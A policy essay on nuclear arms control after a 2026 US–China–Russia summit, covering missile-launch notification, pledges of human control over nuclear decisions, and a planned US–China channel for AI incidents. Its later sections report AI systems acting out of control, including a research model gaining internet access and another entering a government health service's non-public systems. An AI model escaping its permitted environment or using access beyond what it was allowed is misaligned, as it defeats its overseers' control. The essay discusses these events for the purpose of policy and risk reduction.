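Some participants also benefit from the summit format itself. Xi and Putin both recalled the three countries' wartime alliance. Jonathan Eyal, of the London think tank RUSI, said that Putin "gained credibility and escape from pariah status", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin conclude historic summit* (2026). If he is right, Russia has a reason to want more summits even if they achieve nothing on weapons. Regular meetings of less senior officials would offer less prestige, so attendance at them would be a better test of interest in arms control.

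Parallel talks between pairs of countries are easier to start, and some already exist. Russian and Chinese officials hold regular consultations, and met in Beijing two days before New START expired. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) reports that American officials have been talking quietly with China about its growing arsenal and the US allegation that it carried out a small nuclear explosion in June 2020. CNN reported in October that Washington had discussed reciprocal visits to nuclear test sites and that China had proposed visits to each other's weapons laboratories. Chinese officials denied making that proposal. The conflicting accounts show how fragile such contacts are, but reciprocal visits would be more concrete than anything in the Shenzhen declaration.

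Albertson proposes starting with a treaty between the United States and Russia. It would revive data exchanges, notifications and inspections, and add inspections of warhead storage sites. It would set either no central limits or limits well above New START's, so that the United States could respond to China. Either party could leave under agreed conditions, which would relate to Chinese expansion for the United States and to US missile defences for Russia.

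A treaty without limits would reduce the worst-case guessing that followed New START and avoid the parity problem. But the exit clause shows how hard it is to keep China out of a two-way treaty. If the clause took effect when China reached 1,000 warheads, which American officials expect by 2030, the treaty might last only a few years. Albertson also seems too confident that all this is "realistic and achievable". Russia refused to readmit inspectors even to its missile bases in 2022, and storage sites are more sensitive.

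The P5 process is the only one of these formats that already brings all the relevant governments together. Since 2010 officials from the five states have met occasionally, at deputy-minister or technical-expert level, to explain their nuclear policies to one another. National leaders have never attended. The main products are the 2022 statement, which the leaders issued together, and the glossary. Kimball concludes that the process has not produced "tangible results on arms control and disarmament", and the record supports that.

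But the P5 process has lasted. Officials met in New York in the week of 5 October 2026, with Russia still at war in Ukraine, and did not publicise the meeting or its results. A government gives up little by sending an official to a meeting that few people know about, which may be why the process survives. The low profile may also be why it achieves so little. France, the current chair, wants the five to discuss reducing strategic risks, a moratorium on producing material for nuclear weapons, the treaty banning nuclear tests, and a new security framework.

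In May, France, Britain and the United States suggested narrower talks within the P5 on monitoring nuclear tests, including better ways to detect very small explosions. This would be a good subject for the five countries because it requires no agreement on the size of arsenals. But at a public event at the United Nations on 8 October, Yeaw repeated American accusations of secret testing by China and Russia. In advertising the event, the US mission had called the norm against testing an "illusion". Observers called the presentation "confrontational", the Arms Control Association reported, and it has left the prospects for the talks unclear. Public accusations may be justified, but Washington would have done better to let the monitoring talks start first.

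Albertson suggests using the P5 for a second treaty, in which the five would share information about their nuclear holdings and allow limited visits. Albertson accepts that a treaty with so many members would have to be shallower than one between Washington and Moscow. The five-party treaty would meet Russia's demand to include Britain and France. If China refused, everyone would see that it was blocking progress.

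That last argument fits poorly with the rest of Albertson's brief, which criticises "performative" proposals that governments make to blame others. The proposal would also require Britain and France to change course, because both have become more secretive about their warhead numbers. If they agreed to share their figures, even confidentially, the offer would be more than a way to embarrass China.

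### Notice of missile launches

The day before the summit, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's nuclear moment* (2026) listed five results that would make it worthwhile. The three countries could commit to human control of nuclear decisions and to fail-safe reviews of their own systems. The United States and China could improve their crisis communications and begin talks on notifying each other of missile tests. All three could back American dialogues with Russia and with China. The declaration contains none of these, although the promised three-way dialogue could lead to some of them. The organisation had also said it would be significant if the leaders committed to start such dialogues and gave their officials clear instructions, and the presidents did commit but did not give the instructions.

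Notice of missile tests is the most practical item on the list. Russia already has such agreements with both the United States and China, so only one between the United States and China is missing. Under the US–Russian agreement of 1988, each side gives at least 24 hours' notice before launching a long-range missile, including the planned date, the launch area and the expected landing area.

Suppose American satellites detect a missile rising from western China during a crisis over Taiwan. Officers who had received no notice of a launch would have a few minutes to decide whether it was a test, an accident or the start of an attack. If China had announced a test from that area for that day, a single missile on the expected path would cause little alarm. Announcing tests would also make an unannounced launch, or ten launches instead of one, stand out more clearly. China could in theory use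 an announced test to disguise a real attack, but it would gain very little because one missile could not destroy the American forces.

This kind of transparency also reveals little extra information. A country that tests a missile over the ocean usually has to warn ships and aircraft to stay away, which already reveals roughly when and where the missile will come down. The notice would add the launch area, but nothing about the warhead, the missile's accuracy or the number of missiles in service. In September 2024, China notified Washington before firing an intercontinental missile into the Pacific, even though no agreement required it to.

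Beijing may still refuse to make this a rule. Albertson argues that China and Russia see an advantage in keeping their rivals uncertain, and Chinese officials have turned down other American proposals to reduce risks. Chinese planners might also fear that making a crisis feel safer would encourage the United States to take more risks near Taiwan. Beijing would find an agreement limited to long-range missiles easier to accept than one covering every ballistic missile, because China relies on shorter-range missiles for a conventional war in the region and would not want to announce each test of them. The narrower agreement would leave out many launches but cover the ones that American officers are most likely to mistake for a nuclear attack on the United States.

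## Pledges to keep nuclear decisions under human control

The Shenzhen declaration does not include the commitment on AI in nuclear command that negotiators had reportedly discussed. Several nuclear powers had already made similar pledges, but the wording of each pledge differs, and it determines how much of the process of starting a nuclear war they may leave to software.

### What governments have promised

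In June 2022 Britain's defence ministry promised to keep "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times, regardless of how it used AI. That summer Britain, France and the United States told the other members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that people would stay in control of "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. The Biden administration's Nuclear Posture Review repeated the promise in October, describing it as keeping a human "in the loop".

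China also made a pledge on 16 November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This pledge is much narrower than the earlier ones because it covers only the decision itself. It does not restrict a program that filters radar data or recommends targets, since such a program informs the decision without making it.

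A year later, the UN General Assembly went further in a non-binding resolution of 1 December 2025, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). It demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems as a whole. It also urged the nuclear powers to publish policies stating that AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use, and to explain voluntarily, as far as national security allows, how they put those policies into practice.

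| Text | What people must control | Nuclear-armed states that backed it |
|---|---|---|
| Joint promise, 2022 | Actions critical to informing and executing a decision | Britain, France, United States |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | The decision itself | China, United States |
| UN resolution, 2025 | Entire command, control and communications systems | None |

The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) reports that France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States voted against it, while China, India and Pakistan abstained.

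France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), also delivered for Britain and the United States, objected that the resolution did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI. This is fair, because the resolution mentions benefits only for disarmament, such as better verification. But it is a weak reason for voting against the resolution, given that China abstained for similar reasons. In the same speech, the three governments repeated their 2022 promise, which at least showed that the Trump administration still stood by it.

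Russia argued that it was premature for the General Assembly to discuss the subject before the nuclear powers had discussed it among themselves. It has made no pledge of its own. Su and colleagues list Russia with India, Israel and North Korea as states that had no clear official position on AI and nuclear weapons as of October 2025. Russia's argument would be more convincing if it had proposed such a discussion in the P5 process. It may have done so privately, but nothing public has come of it.

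The nuclear powers also resisted individual parts of the resolution. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025), a record kept by a disarmament monitoring group, shows that the United States, Britain, France and Russia requested votes on the text. Eight states voted against the paragraph that put the subject on the agenda for the session beginning in September 2026, though it commits states only to another discussion.

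At a meeting in early December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons also called for keeping them under human control, according to the Mexican newspaper Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026). The nuclear powers did not attend.

### The military-AI summits

A separate series of summits, Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), has covered military AI more generally. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a broad call for responsible use at the first summit, in The Hague in February 2023. The Dutch hosts did not invite Russia.

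At the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 governments endorsed a more detailed document that included the broad wording on "informing and executing" nuclear decisions. The United States endorsed it, but China did not. China may have had other objections to the document, but two months later Xi accepted the narrower wording in Lima.

The organisers postponed the third summit, as SIPRI notes, and held it in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed the final document. Britain and France endorsed it, but the United States and China did not.

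The United States has also changed its position in the General Assembly. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that it supported a general resolution on military AI in 2024 but opposed a similar one in 2025, warning of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control". The 2025 resolution passed anyway and led to a three-day exchange of views in Geneva in June 2026. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, calls this the first such gathering under UN auspices.

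The Trump administration has kept the nuclear pledge but rejected most of the forums that might develop it. These positions are compatible because a government can believe that a person should order any nuclear launch without wanting 190 other governments to discuss how to ensure this.

### Authorising, vetoing and confirming

"Human control" can describe at least three arrangements. In the first, which specialists often call a human "in the loop", no launch happens until a person authorises it. In the second, often called a human "on the loop", the system will launch unless a person vetoes it. In the third, a person must approve the launch, but software has already chosen what that person is asked to approve.

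The difference between authorising and vetoing a launch is clearest when communications fail. If a false alarm sounds and the line to the leader goes dead, a system that needs the leader's authorisation will not launch, but one that launches unless the leader vetoes it will.

A government might still want an arrangement closer to a human veto, because a system that waits for authorisation cannot retaliate if the first strike kills everyone able to give the order. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for this problem. By most accounts, leaders had to activate it in advance, and it would then check for signs of a nuclear attack and a loss of contact with the command. If it found both, it would give launch authority to a small crew in a bunker. People were still involved, but software helped determine who could launch.

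Confirming is harder to distinguish from authorising, because the person presses the same button in both cases. The difference is whether they could realistically have chosen otherwise. A leader who sees evidence that has not passed through the software, and has time to ask for another option, is making a decision. A leader who has neither is mostly approving the software's choice.

Governments have also not agreed on when a "decision" starts. Su and colleagues describe how American military commands nominate, vet and select nuclear targets, and how the defence secretary approves the plans. This happens long before a crisis. In India, only a political council can authorise nuclear use, but a separate executive council advises it. If software chooses the targets or writes the advice, a government could say the software only helped prepare the decision. The 2022 pledge seems to cover such work,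 but Su and colleagues point out that no government has fully explained which actions it considers "critical".

### A warning in which everyone keeps the pledge

Suppose country A keeps missiles in silos and plans to launch them before an incoming attack can destroy them. During a crisis, its satellites detect five flashes near a missile base in country B. They come from a fire at a fuel depot, but nobody in A knows this.

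A's warning software combines the satellite data with intercepted messages and discards whatever it rates as noise, including a call to the local fire brigade. It displays five missiles and a 92 percent probability of attack. A duty officer has to confirm the warning and compares the display with a second screen, which matches because both use the same filtered data.

Another program calculates that the leader has eight minutes to decide. A third prepares the options, leaving out those that did badly in simulations, including waiting for the radars and telephoning B's leader, and ranks the three remaining strikes. The leader asks whether the warning is reliable, learns that the system has not been wrong in ten years, and picks the smallest strike. Officers authenticate the order and the crews turn their keys.

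A has kept the literal terms of the Biden–Xi promise, since a person confirmed the warning, a person chose the strike and people launched it. Yet software had determined what counted as evidence, how long the leader had and which options were available. Whether A also met the broader 2022 wording is open to dispute. A critic could reasonably say that filtering the data was "critical to informing" the decision, and A could reasonably reply that an officer had checked the result.

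Requiring more people to approve a launch might not help. Suppose three people must all approve it, and each has a 70 percent chance of spotting a false alarm. If they judge independently, all three miss it only 2.7 percent of the time (0.3³). But if they rely on the same screen and either all spot the mistake or all miss it, they miss it 30 percent of the time, as often as one person would alone.

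Leaders have always chosen from options prepared by others, and human staff can leave out good ones too. A better warning system might have recognised the fire and never raised the alarm. Because of this benefit, which Paris, London and Washington wanted the resolution to acknowledge, a country with more AI in its warning system could be safer than one with less. The pledge treats both countries the same because it covers who decides but not how good their information is.

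The American military already uses AI in this kind of work. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes the head of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, as telling Congress in March that AI was now "integral" to its mission because it helps to analyse "vast data streams". This suggests that the first steps in the scenario are more realistic than the last, though it does not mean that AI is choosing nuclear options.

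### Why nobody can check a bare pledge

A visitor to A's command post could not tell how much its officers rely on the software, and the government could alter the arrangement the next day by changing a setting.

A good record would also prove little. No country has ordered a nuclear strike since 1945, so every country would appear to have kept the pledge so far, whatever its command system looks like. Even an honest government may not know whether its officers would overrule the software in a real emergency, since researchers have found automation bias in other settings.

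To prove that humans control its nuclear decisions, a state would have to reveal how quickly its leader must decide, which sensors its software relies on and which links carry the launch order, so the trade-off between transparency and security is severe. According to Mennesson and Harjani, Pakistan complained that the General Assembly's resolution overlooked differences in how nuclear powers run their command systems and how much they disclose about them.

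### Giving the pledge substance

Much of the pressure for firmer pledges has come from outside government. In July 2026 a group of Nobel laureates, technologists and nuclear experts issued an appeal from Rome asking governments, with help from AI developers and researchers, to avoid recklessly integrating AI into nuclear operations. Around the same time an assembly of laureates met at nearby Castel Gandolfo, where Jason Pruet of OpenAI sat on the nuclear weapons panel.

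Private citizens wrote the appeal, so it contains no information about any country's systems. Its most useful feature may be the role it gives to developers, who know how their models tend to fail and may supply those models to militaries. Developers would probably be more willing to discuss general weaknesses than particular military contracts.

Kimball, who also spoke at the assembly, agrees that a human should stay in the loop but considers this insufficient. He wants the major nuclear powers to commit jointly to "effective" human control and then take several steps to make that commitment concrete. A rival would learn far more from some of these steps than from others.

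The P5 could agree on a definition of "human control" and add it to their glossary. Su and colleagues found that China and the United States differ even on what "nuclear command, control and communications" means. In China the term mainly refers to the software and applications used in technical command systems, while the American definition includes the infrastructure for warning, planning and decision-making. A shared promise about such systems would therefore cover more on the American side than on the Chinese one.

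A useful definition of human control might require that a person act before any weapon launches, and that this person see at least one source of evidence that AI has not processed. Rivals would learn how a state understands its pledge, but almost nothing about its equipment. That makes this proposal the safest, but also the easiest for a state to accept without changing anything.

In a fail-safe review, a government asks experts with access to secret information to look for ways its nuclear weapons might be used by accident, without authorisation or because of a false warning. The United States began one in 1990, led by the former UN ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick, and Congress ordered another in the defence act for 2022. Reviewers could go through the fuel-depot scenario step by step to find where someone could have stopped it.

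A rival would learn only that the review had taken place, plus whatever summary the government published. It could not tell a serious review from a superficial one, but it would still benefit from a serious one, because every fault the reviewing state fixes makes that state less likely to attack its rival by mistake. Governments could start these reviews without negotiating, and there is no obvious good reason for any of them to wait.

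Kimball wants military officials to report regularly on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations and on how they limit the risks. The General Assembly's version is weaker because it is voluntary and covers policies rather than tools.

SIPRI (2026) surveyed AI in the nuclear systems of China, India and the United States, but official positions were so unclear that it had to rely on technical journals and on media and industry reports. A short official list of AI functions, such as "sorting satellite images" or "drafting response options", would give a rival something specific to ask about. Spies could also check the list, so a government that left out an important tool would run some risk of being caught.

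If one state tells another that it uses AI to sort satellite images, the other learns roughly where errors could arise, but naming the model and its training data would also reveal how to deceive it. A reasonable report would give only the system's function and whether a person checks the output against other evidence.

Kimball also calls for independent audits to check that militaries follow best practice. No nuclear power would accept foreign auditors, because they would learn too much. National auditors with security clearances could see everything, but a rival would get only their verdict and would have to decide whether to believe it.

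The auditors could make that verdict more informative by testing people rather than reading code. They could insert false alarms into exercises without warning the crews and count how often the crews reject them. If the standard is that a crew should accept fewer than 5 percent of false alarms, a crew would have to reject 59 in a row to show with 95 percent confidence that it meets the standard. A crew that accepts exactly 5 percent would reject 59 in a row only about one time in 20 (0.95⁵⁹).

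The result would give a rival one number and no technical details. But crews that face a false alarm in every exercise will come to expect false alarms, and might then be slower to believe a real warning. A government might also prefer not to publish the number, because a low score would embarrass it and a high one might suggest that its officers would hesitate to retaliate.

**Technical firebreaks.** A firebreak is a barrier that prevents an AI system from taking actions that could lead to nuclear escalation. Kimball suggests that nuclear powers hold technical talks on building firebreaks into their command systems. For example, a physical gap could prevent a network that directs conventional strikes from sending anything to nuclear forces, so that no software error could turn a conventional order into a nuclear one.

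Another state would learn that a barrier exists and roughly where, which would reassure it but also help it map the command system. The two sides could limit this by exchanging designs for a standard barrier without disclosing where they have installed it. A bigger problem is that a firebreak stops machines from acting but not from advising people. It would have made no difference in the fuel-depot scenario, because people carried out every step after the warning.

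More time would have helped A's leader more than any of these measures. Kimball also wants nuclear powers to move away from plans for prompt retaliation. Su and colleagues think that shared recognition of the risks of launching on AI-generated warnings could create an opening for agreement, but they observe that states seem more committed to launch-on-warning than before.

### Is a cheap promise worth having?

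Sceptics object that hardly any leader wants to give a machine the power to start a nuclear war, so a government that promises not to do so gives up nothing and changes nothing. A rival learns very little from the signature, because sincere and insincere governments would both sign.

A government can learn more about a rival from a commitment that an insincere rival would be less likely to accept than a sincere one. Suppose Washington thinks there is an 80 percent chance that Moscow keeps people in control of nuclear decisions. If Moscow would sign a pledge either way, its signature leaves the estimate at 80 percent. Suppose Washington instead proposes an audit that a sincere government would accept half the time and an insincere one a quarter of the time. If Moscow accepts, the estimate rises to about 89 percent. If it refuses, the estimate falls only to about 73 percent, because even a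 sincere government often has secrets to protect. On these invented numbers, the audit is worth proposing, but a refusal should not cause much alarm.

Supporters reply that a modest promise can start a harder discussion. Mennesson and Harjani call the General Assembly's resolution a "first stepping stone", and think the nuclear powers opposed it because even a non-binding text can create expectations they would rather avoid. This argument has some merit. Four of the five recognised nuclear powers would hardly have voted against a resolution so close to what three of them already promise if they thought it would place no constraint on them. Perimeter also suggests that giving machines some part in a launch is not as unthinkable as sceptics assume.

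But there has been little sign so far of the harder discussion. China and the United States have not published a shared definition of human control in the two years since Lima, and Kimball says the nuclear powers have failed to hold sustained talks on how to apply it. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, describes the resolution as a cautious step that rivalry and uneven commitments still limit.

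The sceptics are therefore right about the pledge as it stands, but that is a reason to ask for more rather than to drop it. A Russian signature would be worth having, because Russia has the largest arsenal and has made no such promise. Its officials would at least have to answer when others asked what the promise meant. However, negotiators should not concede much to get it. If Moscow asked for a concession on missile defence, that would be too much for Washington to give in return for a one-sentence statement.

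### Autonomous weapons and the open-membership approach

Negotiations on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention, are open to far more countries. Governments have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Delegates from more than 120 states attended the treaty's review conference in Geneva in November 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged the delegates to move towards a legally binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026).

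On 21 November, nations at UN talks on autonomous weapons committed to developing rules by 2028, but Russian opposition weakened the agreement, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The nations left open whether the rules would be legally binding.

The convention works by consensus, so one determined government can delay or weaken almost any proposal. The General Assembly votes, so it could pass a resolution on autonomous weapons in 2025 by 164 to 6. It also adopted its nuclear resolution within weeks of the first draft, but no country with nuclear weapons supported it. The Geneva result took over a decade and is vague, but Russia and the United States are part of it.

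Open membership makes more sense for drones than for nuclear command. Dozens of countries can build or buy armed drones, and rules that left most of them out would achieve little. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and the other governments have no nuclear command systems to disclose or change. They can press the nine to explain themselves, but a detailed exchange about warning software would probably need a much smaller group.

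The Geneva talks could still help that smaller group. Su and colleagues note that earlier debates on autonomous weapons have shaped the discussion of human control over nuclear weapons, especially on accountability and the ability to intervene. If the experts can agree by 2028 on what a person must know and be able to stop before a drone attacks, the nuclear powers will have a definition they can adopt. Some of them may resist clear wording in Geneva for that reason.

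## The US–China dialogue on AI and its channel for reporting incidents

In September 2026 China and the United States agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. This is one of the easier steps for two rivals to take, because sending a warning reveals far less than proving that humans control a nuclear command system. But a warning is useful only if it arrives in time and the other side believes it, and neither government has published rules for sending one.

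### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The two governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to them. Officials from the White House and the State Department led the American side, and the foreign ministry led the Chinese one. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to American technology restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. They held no second round before Biden left office, although he and Xi promised in November 2024 to maintain human control of nuclear weapons.

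Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng for trade talks at JPMorgan's headquarters in New York on 20 September 2026. Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). He then told CNBC that the risks to cover included non-state actors and rogue agents, meaning AI systems acting outside their operators' control (Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*). The Chinese state account, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), has one sentence on AI and does not mention the proposal.

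Two days before the meeting, CNN had reported an error that could have caused a serious confrontation. According to Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site, an American special operations analyst used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship during the war with Iran, and the chatbot produced a report that the ship was taking nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and troops had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The commentary suggests that this episode led to the channel. The dates fit, but neither government has linked the two, and two days is very little time to prepare a proposal.

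Donald Trump and Xi endorsed the dialogue and the channel during Xi's state visit later that week. On 10 November Bessent gave the fullest account so far of the American agenda. According to Reuters' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, Reuters reported.

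It is unclear whether the exchange due in November took place. Trump and Xi talked for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a friendly meeting that left the disputes over AI chips unresolved. Trump told NBC that "we didn't get into the definition" of the minimum guardrails for AI that both favoured (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)). Neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the dialogue, a joint document or an opening date for the channel. Washington may count the presidents' conversation as the exchange, though that would be a generous interpretation.

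Bessent claimed one result, telling CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Taken literally, this goes much further than the 2024 promise, which covered only nuclear weapons. But it is one official's description in a television interview, and "involved" is vague.

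### One agreement in two versions

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes the two governments' September texts, which are nearly identical. In both, the governments promise to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and to set up "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The next exchange is due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese text.

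The two sides also use different names for the technology. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", but the Chinese text says "AI" throughout. The difference matters because many researchers use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human. If a chatbot broke into a database and the US sent an urgent notice of a "super intelligence incident", a Chinese duty officer could think something much worse had happened. The two sides should agree on terms before an incident occurs.

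China's account of the presidents' meeting adds that AI "must be kept under human control" and that the two countries can jointly prevent its misuse. The governments disagree, however, about global governance of AI. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that Beijing wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, as writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The two countries can still warn each other about incidents despite this disagreement, provided that neither tries to make the channel a global model.

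### The missing rules

Neither text defines an incident. Huxiu cites CLTR, a British research group that recorded 306 cases of AI acting out of control in July 2026. If the governments reported all of these, they would exchange about ten warnings a day, and officials would soon stop reading them carefully. If they reported only serious cases, and one in a hundred were serious, they would exchange about three warnings a month. Someone would have to decide which cases were serious enough to report, and Huxiu notes that the two sides have not settled whether the sender can set that threshold alone.

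It is also unclear which government should report an incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that Bessent has described each government warning the other about its own models. But several Chinese companies let anyone download their models. If a criminal gang in a third country ran a Chinese model on servers in Virginia, the model's developer might not know, while an American company could see the traffic. A better rule would require the warning to come from whichever government can stop the system.

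The public documents do not specify who would staff the channel or how quickly a warning must be sent. Huxiu points out that China has not named anyone to receive the calls. Bessent has spoken of prompt notice, but Washington cannot warn of an incident that a company has not yet reported to it. California's 2025 law on frontier AI gave developers 24 hours to report a critical safety incident if it posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and 15 days otherwise, which is far too long if the other country's network is under attack.

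The governments also have not said what a warning must contain or what the receiver may do with it. China might pass the details to its own AI companies, publish them, or treat them as an admission of responsibility. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that without shared criteria and an understanding of how to respond, one side could misread a technical event as an attack.

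### Confidence-building, not arms control

In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) suggests judging these plans as confidence-building measures. She argues that they are not arms control, because they would not restrain either country's AI development, change the balance between the two or include any verification.

The incident channel does not seem to be arms control, even by a loose definition, because it only asks governments to talk. Even the looser form of arms control that Kühn and Williams (2024) propose in *Behavioral Arms Control and East Asia* asks governments to refrain from something. It relies on informal restraint on military behaviour, such as exercises and deployments, instead of limits on numbers of weapons. They think this would suit China better, because China takes part in over a dozen multilateral arms control and disarmament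 regimes but avoids bilateral limits on particular weapons.

A better test of the channel is whether a Chinese or American official responding to an alarming event would get accurate information from the other side in time to affect the decision. The channel could do this without affecting the AI race, so it would be unfair to dismiss it on that ground.

### What made the Cold War channels work

Lonergan and LaRoche both look to the Cold War for precedents. The most famous is the hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in June 1963. During the Cuban missile crisis eight months earlier, one long message from Nikita Khrushchev had taken around 12 hours to reach the White House in full. The hotline was a teleprinter rather than a red telephone, and each side wrote in its own language. Writing gave leaders time to choose their words and avoided the errors of hurried interpreting.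 Operators tested the line every hour, so both sides knew that it worked and that somebody was at the other end.

The hotline between Washington and Moscow proved useful in the 1967 Arab–Israeli war. After Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, by mistake, the United States sent carrier aircraft towards it. Soviet commanders could have taken the aircraft for an American intervention against Egypt, so Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow what they were doing. Soviet forces might see the aircraft for themselves, and could compare what they did with the message.

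The US–Soviet accidents agreement of September 1971 added a duty to report, which a hotline alone does not impose. Each side had to notify the other immediately of an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation that could create a risk of nuclear war. It also had to do so if its warning systems detected unidentified objects or signs of interference that could create such a risk. The country whose weapon was involved had to make every effort to render it harmless.

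This is the closest model for an AI channel, because it specifies what triggers a warning and what the sender must do next. It also covers events that the sender cannot yet explain. A company may know within minutes that its AI model broke its restrictions, but may need weeks to learn why.

The 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement dealt with a more routine danger. American and Soviet warships had been shadowing each other at close range and had sometimes collided. Crews had aimed guns at each other, and aircraft had dived at ships. The agreement banned simulated attacks and required ships to keep clear of each other. It did not limit weapons, and it needed no inspectors because the crew of the other ship saw every violation.

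The two navies ran the agreement themselves. They reported incidents through naval attachés and met privately every year to review complaints. The officers cared about the problem because their own ships were at risk, and they could solve it without settling any larger dispute. Still, in 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in Black Sea waters that Moscow claimed as its own and that the agreement did not clearly cover.

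Both captains could see a near-collision at sea, but a country may not notice that a foreign AI system has entered its network, or may notice without knowing whose it is. This makes warnings more valuable but also makes incidents easier to hide. The annual review would still be worth copying. Officials could compare the warnings they sent with the intrusions the other side detected, and ask about any intrusions that nobody had reported.

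### Calls that nobody answered

American experience with hotlines to China is discouraging. The two presidents have had a direct line since 1998. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, Jiang Zemin did not take Bill Clinton's call for about a week. When a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided near Hainan in April 2001, Chinese officials at first did not answer American calls. Kurt Campbell, then the White House's top Asia official, said in 2021 that a hotline to Beijing had "rung in an empty room".

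The two defence ministries agreed on a telephone link in 2008, but they have mainly used it for calls arranged in advance. In August 2022 China cancelled several military dialogues after Nancy Pelosi, Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023, just after an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary.

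The equipment worked in these cases. Chinese officials may have lacked authority to speak before the leadership had settled its position, and refusing a call is also a way to show anger. However, General Mark Milley's Chinese counterpart did take his call in October 2020. American intelligence had suggested that Beijing feared an attack, and Milley called to say that none was planned.

A written warning about an AI incident could avoid some of these difficulties. A duty officer on the receiving side could acknowledge it and pass it to the people who defend the network, without having to agree to a conversation, find a sufficiently senior official or express any view. The United States and Russia already have a similar arrangement under a 2013 agreement to use their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers for messages about cyber incidents.

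The governments also promised in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). A military channel would probably suit a case like the cargo ship better. No AI system had attacked anyone or escaped, so a channel for runaway models might not cover it. If the boarding had gone ahead, China would have needed to hear quickly from the American military that the operation was a mistake.

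### Would OpenAI's September pause have been reportable?

On the day Bessent met He Lifeng, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. The pause, which lasted until 1 October, came after a research model gained limited internet access, as OpenAI explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

The United States would probably not have had to report this under Bessent's original proposal, because limited internet access is not in itself a national security event and Washington would have decided whether the incident qualified. A rule covering every model that got out of its permitted environment would have required a report, but it would also have required reports of many trivial incidents.

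A more practical rule would require a warning if a model has entered a system in the other country, or if its developer cannot rule this out within, say, 24 hours. The September incident would then be reportable only if OpenAI could not quickly establish where the model had been. EconoTimes reports that in June 2026 another OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, the rule would clearly have applied.

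OpenAI would know first, so it would have to tell an American agency, which would check the facts and send the warning. The table shows what a warning might include.

| Information | How it helps the receiver | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| When the model had access | Narrows the search through network records | Very little |
| Internet addresses it used | Helps to find or block its traffic | Part of the company's network |
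| Whether it is still running | Shows how urgent the problem is | Very little |
| How it got out | Lets other developers fix the same flaw | A weakness that attackers could use |
| What it is capable of | Shows how much damage it could do | How advanced the company's secret models are |
| Whether training has stopped | Shows that the company is responding | A delay in the company's plans |

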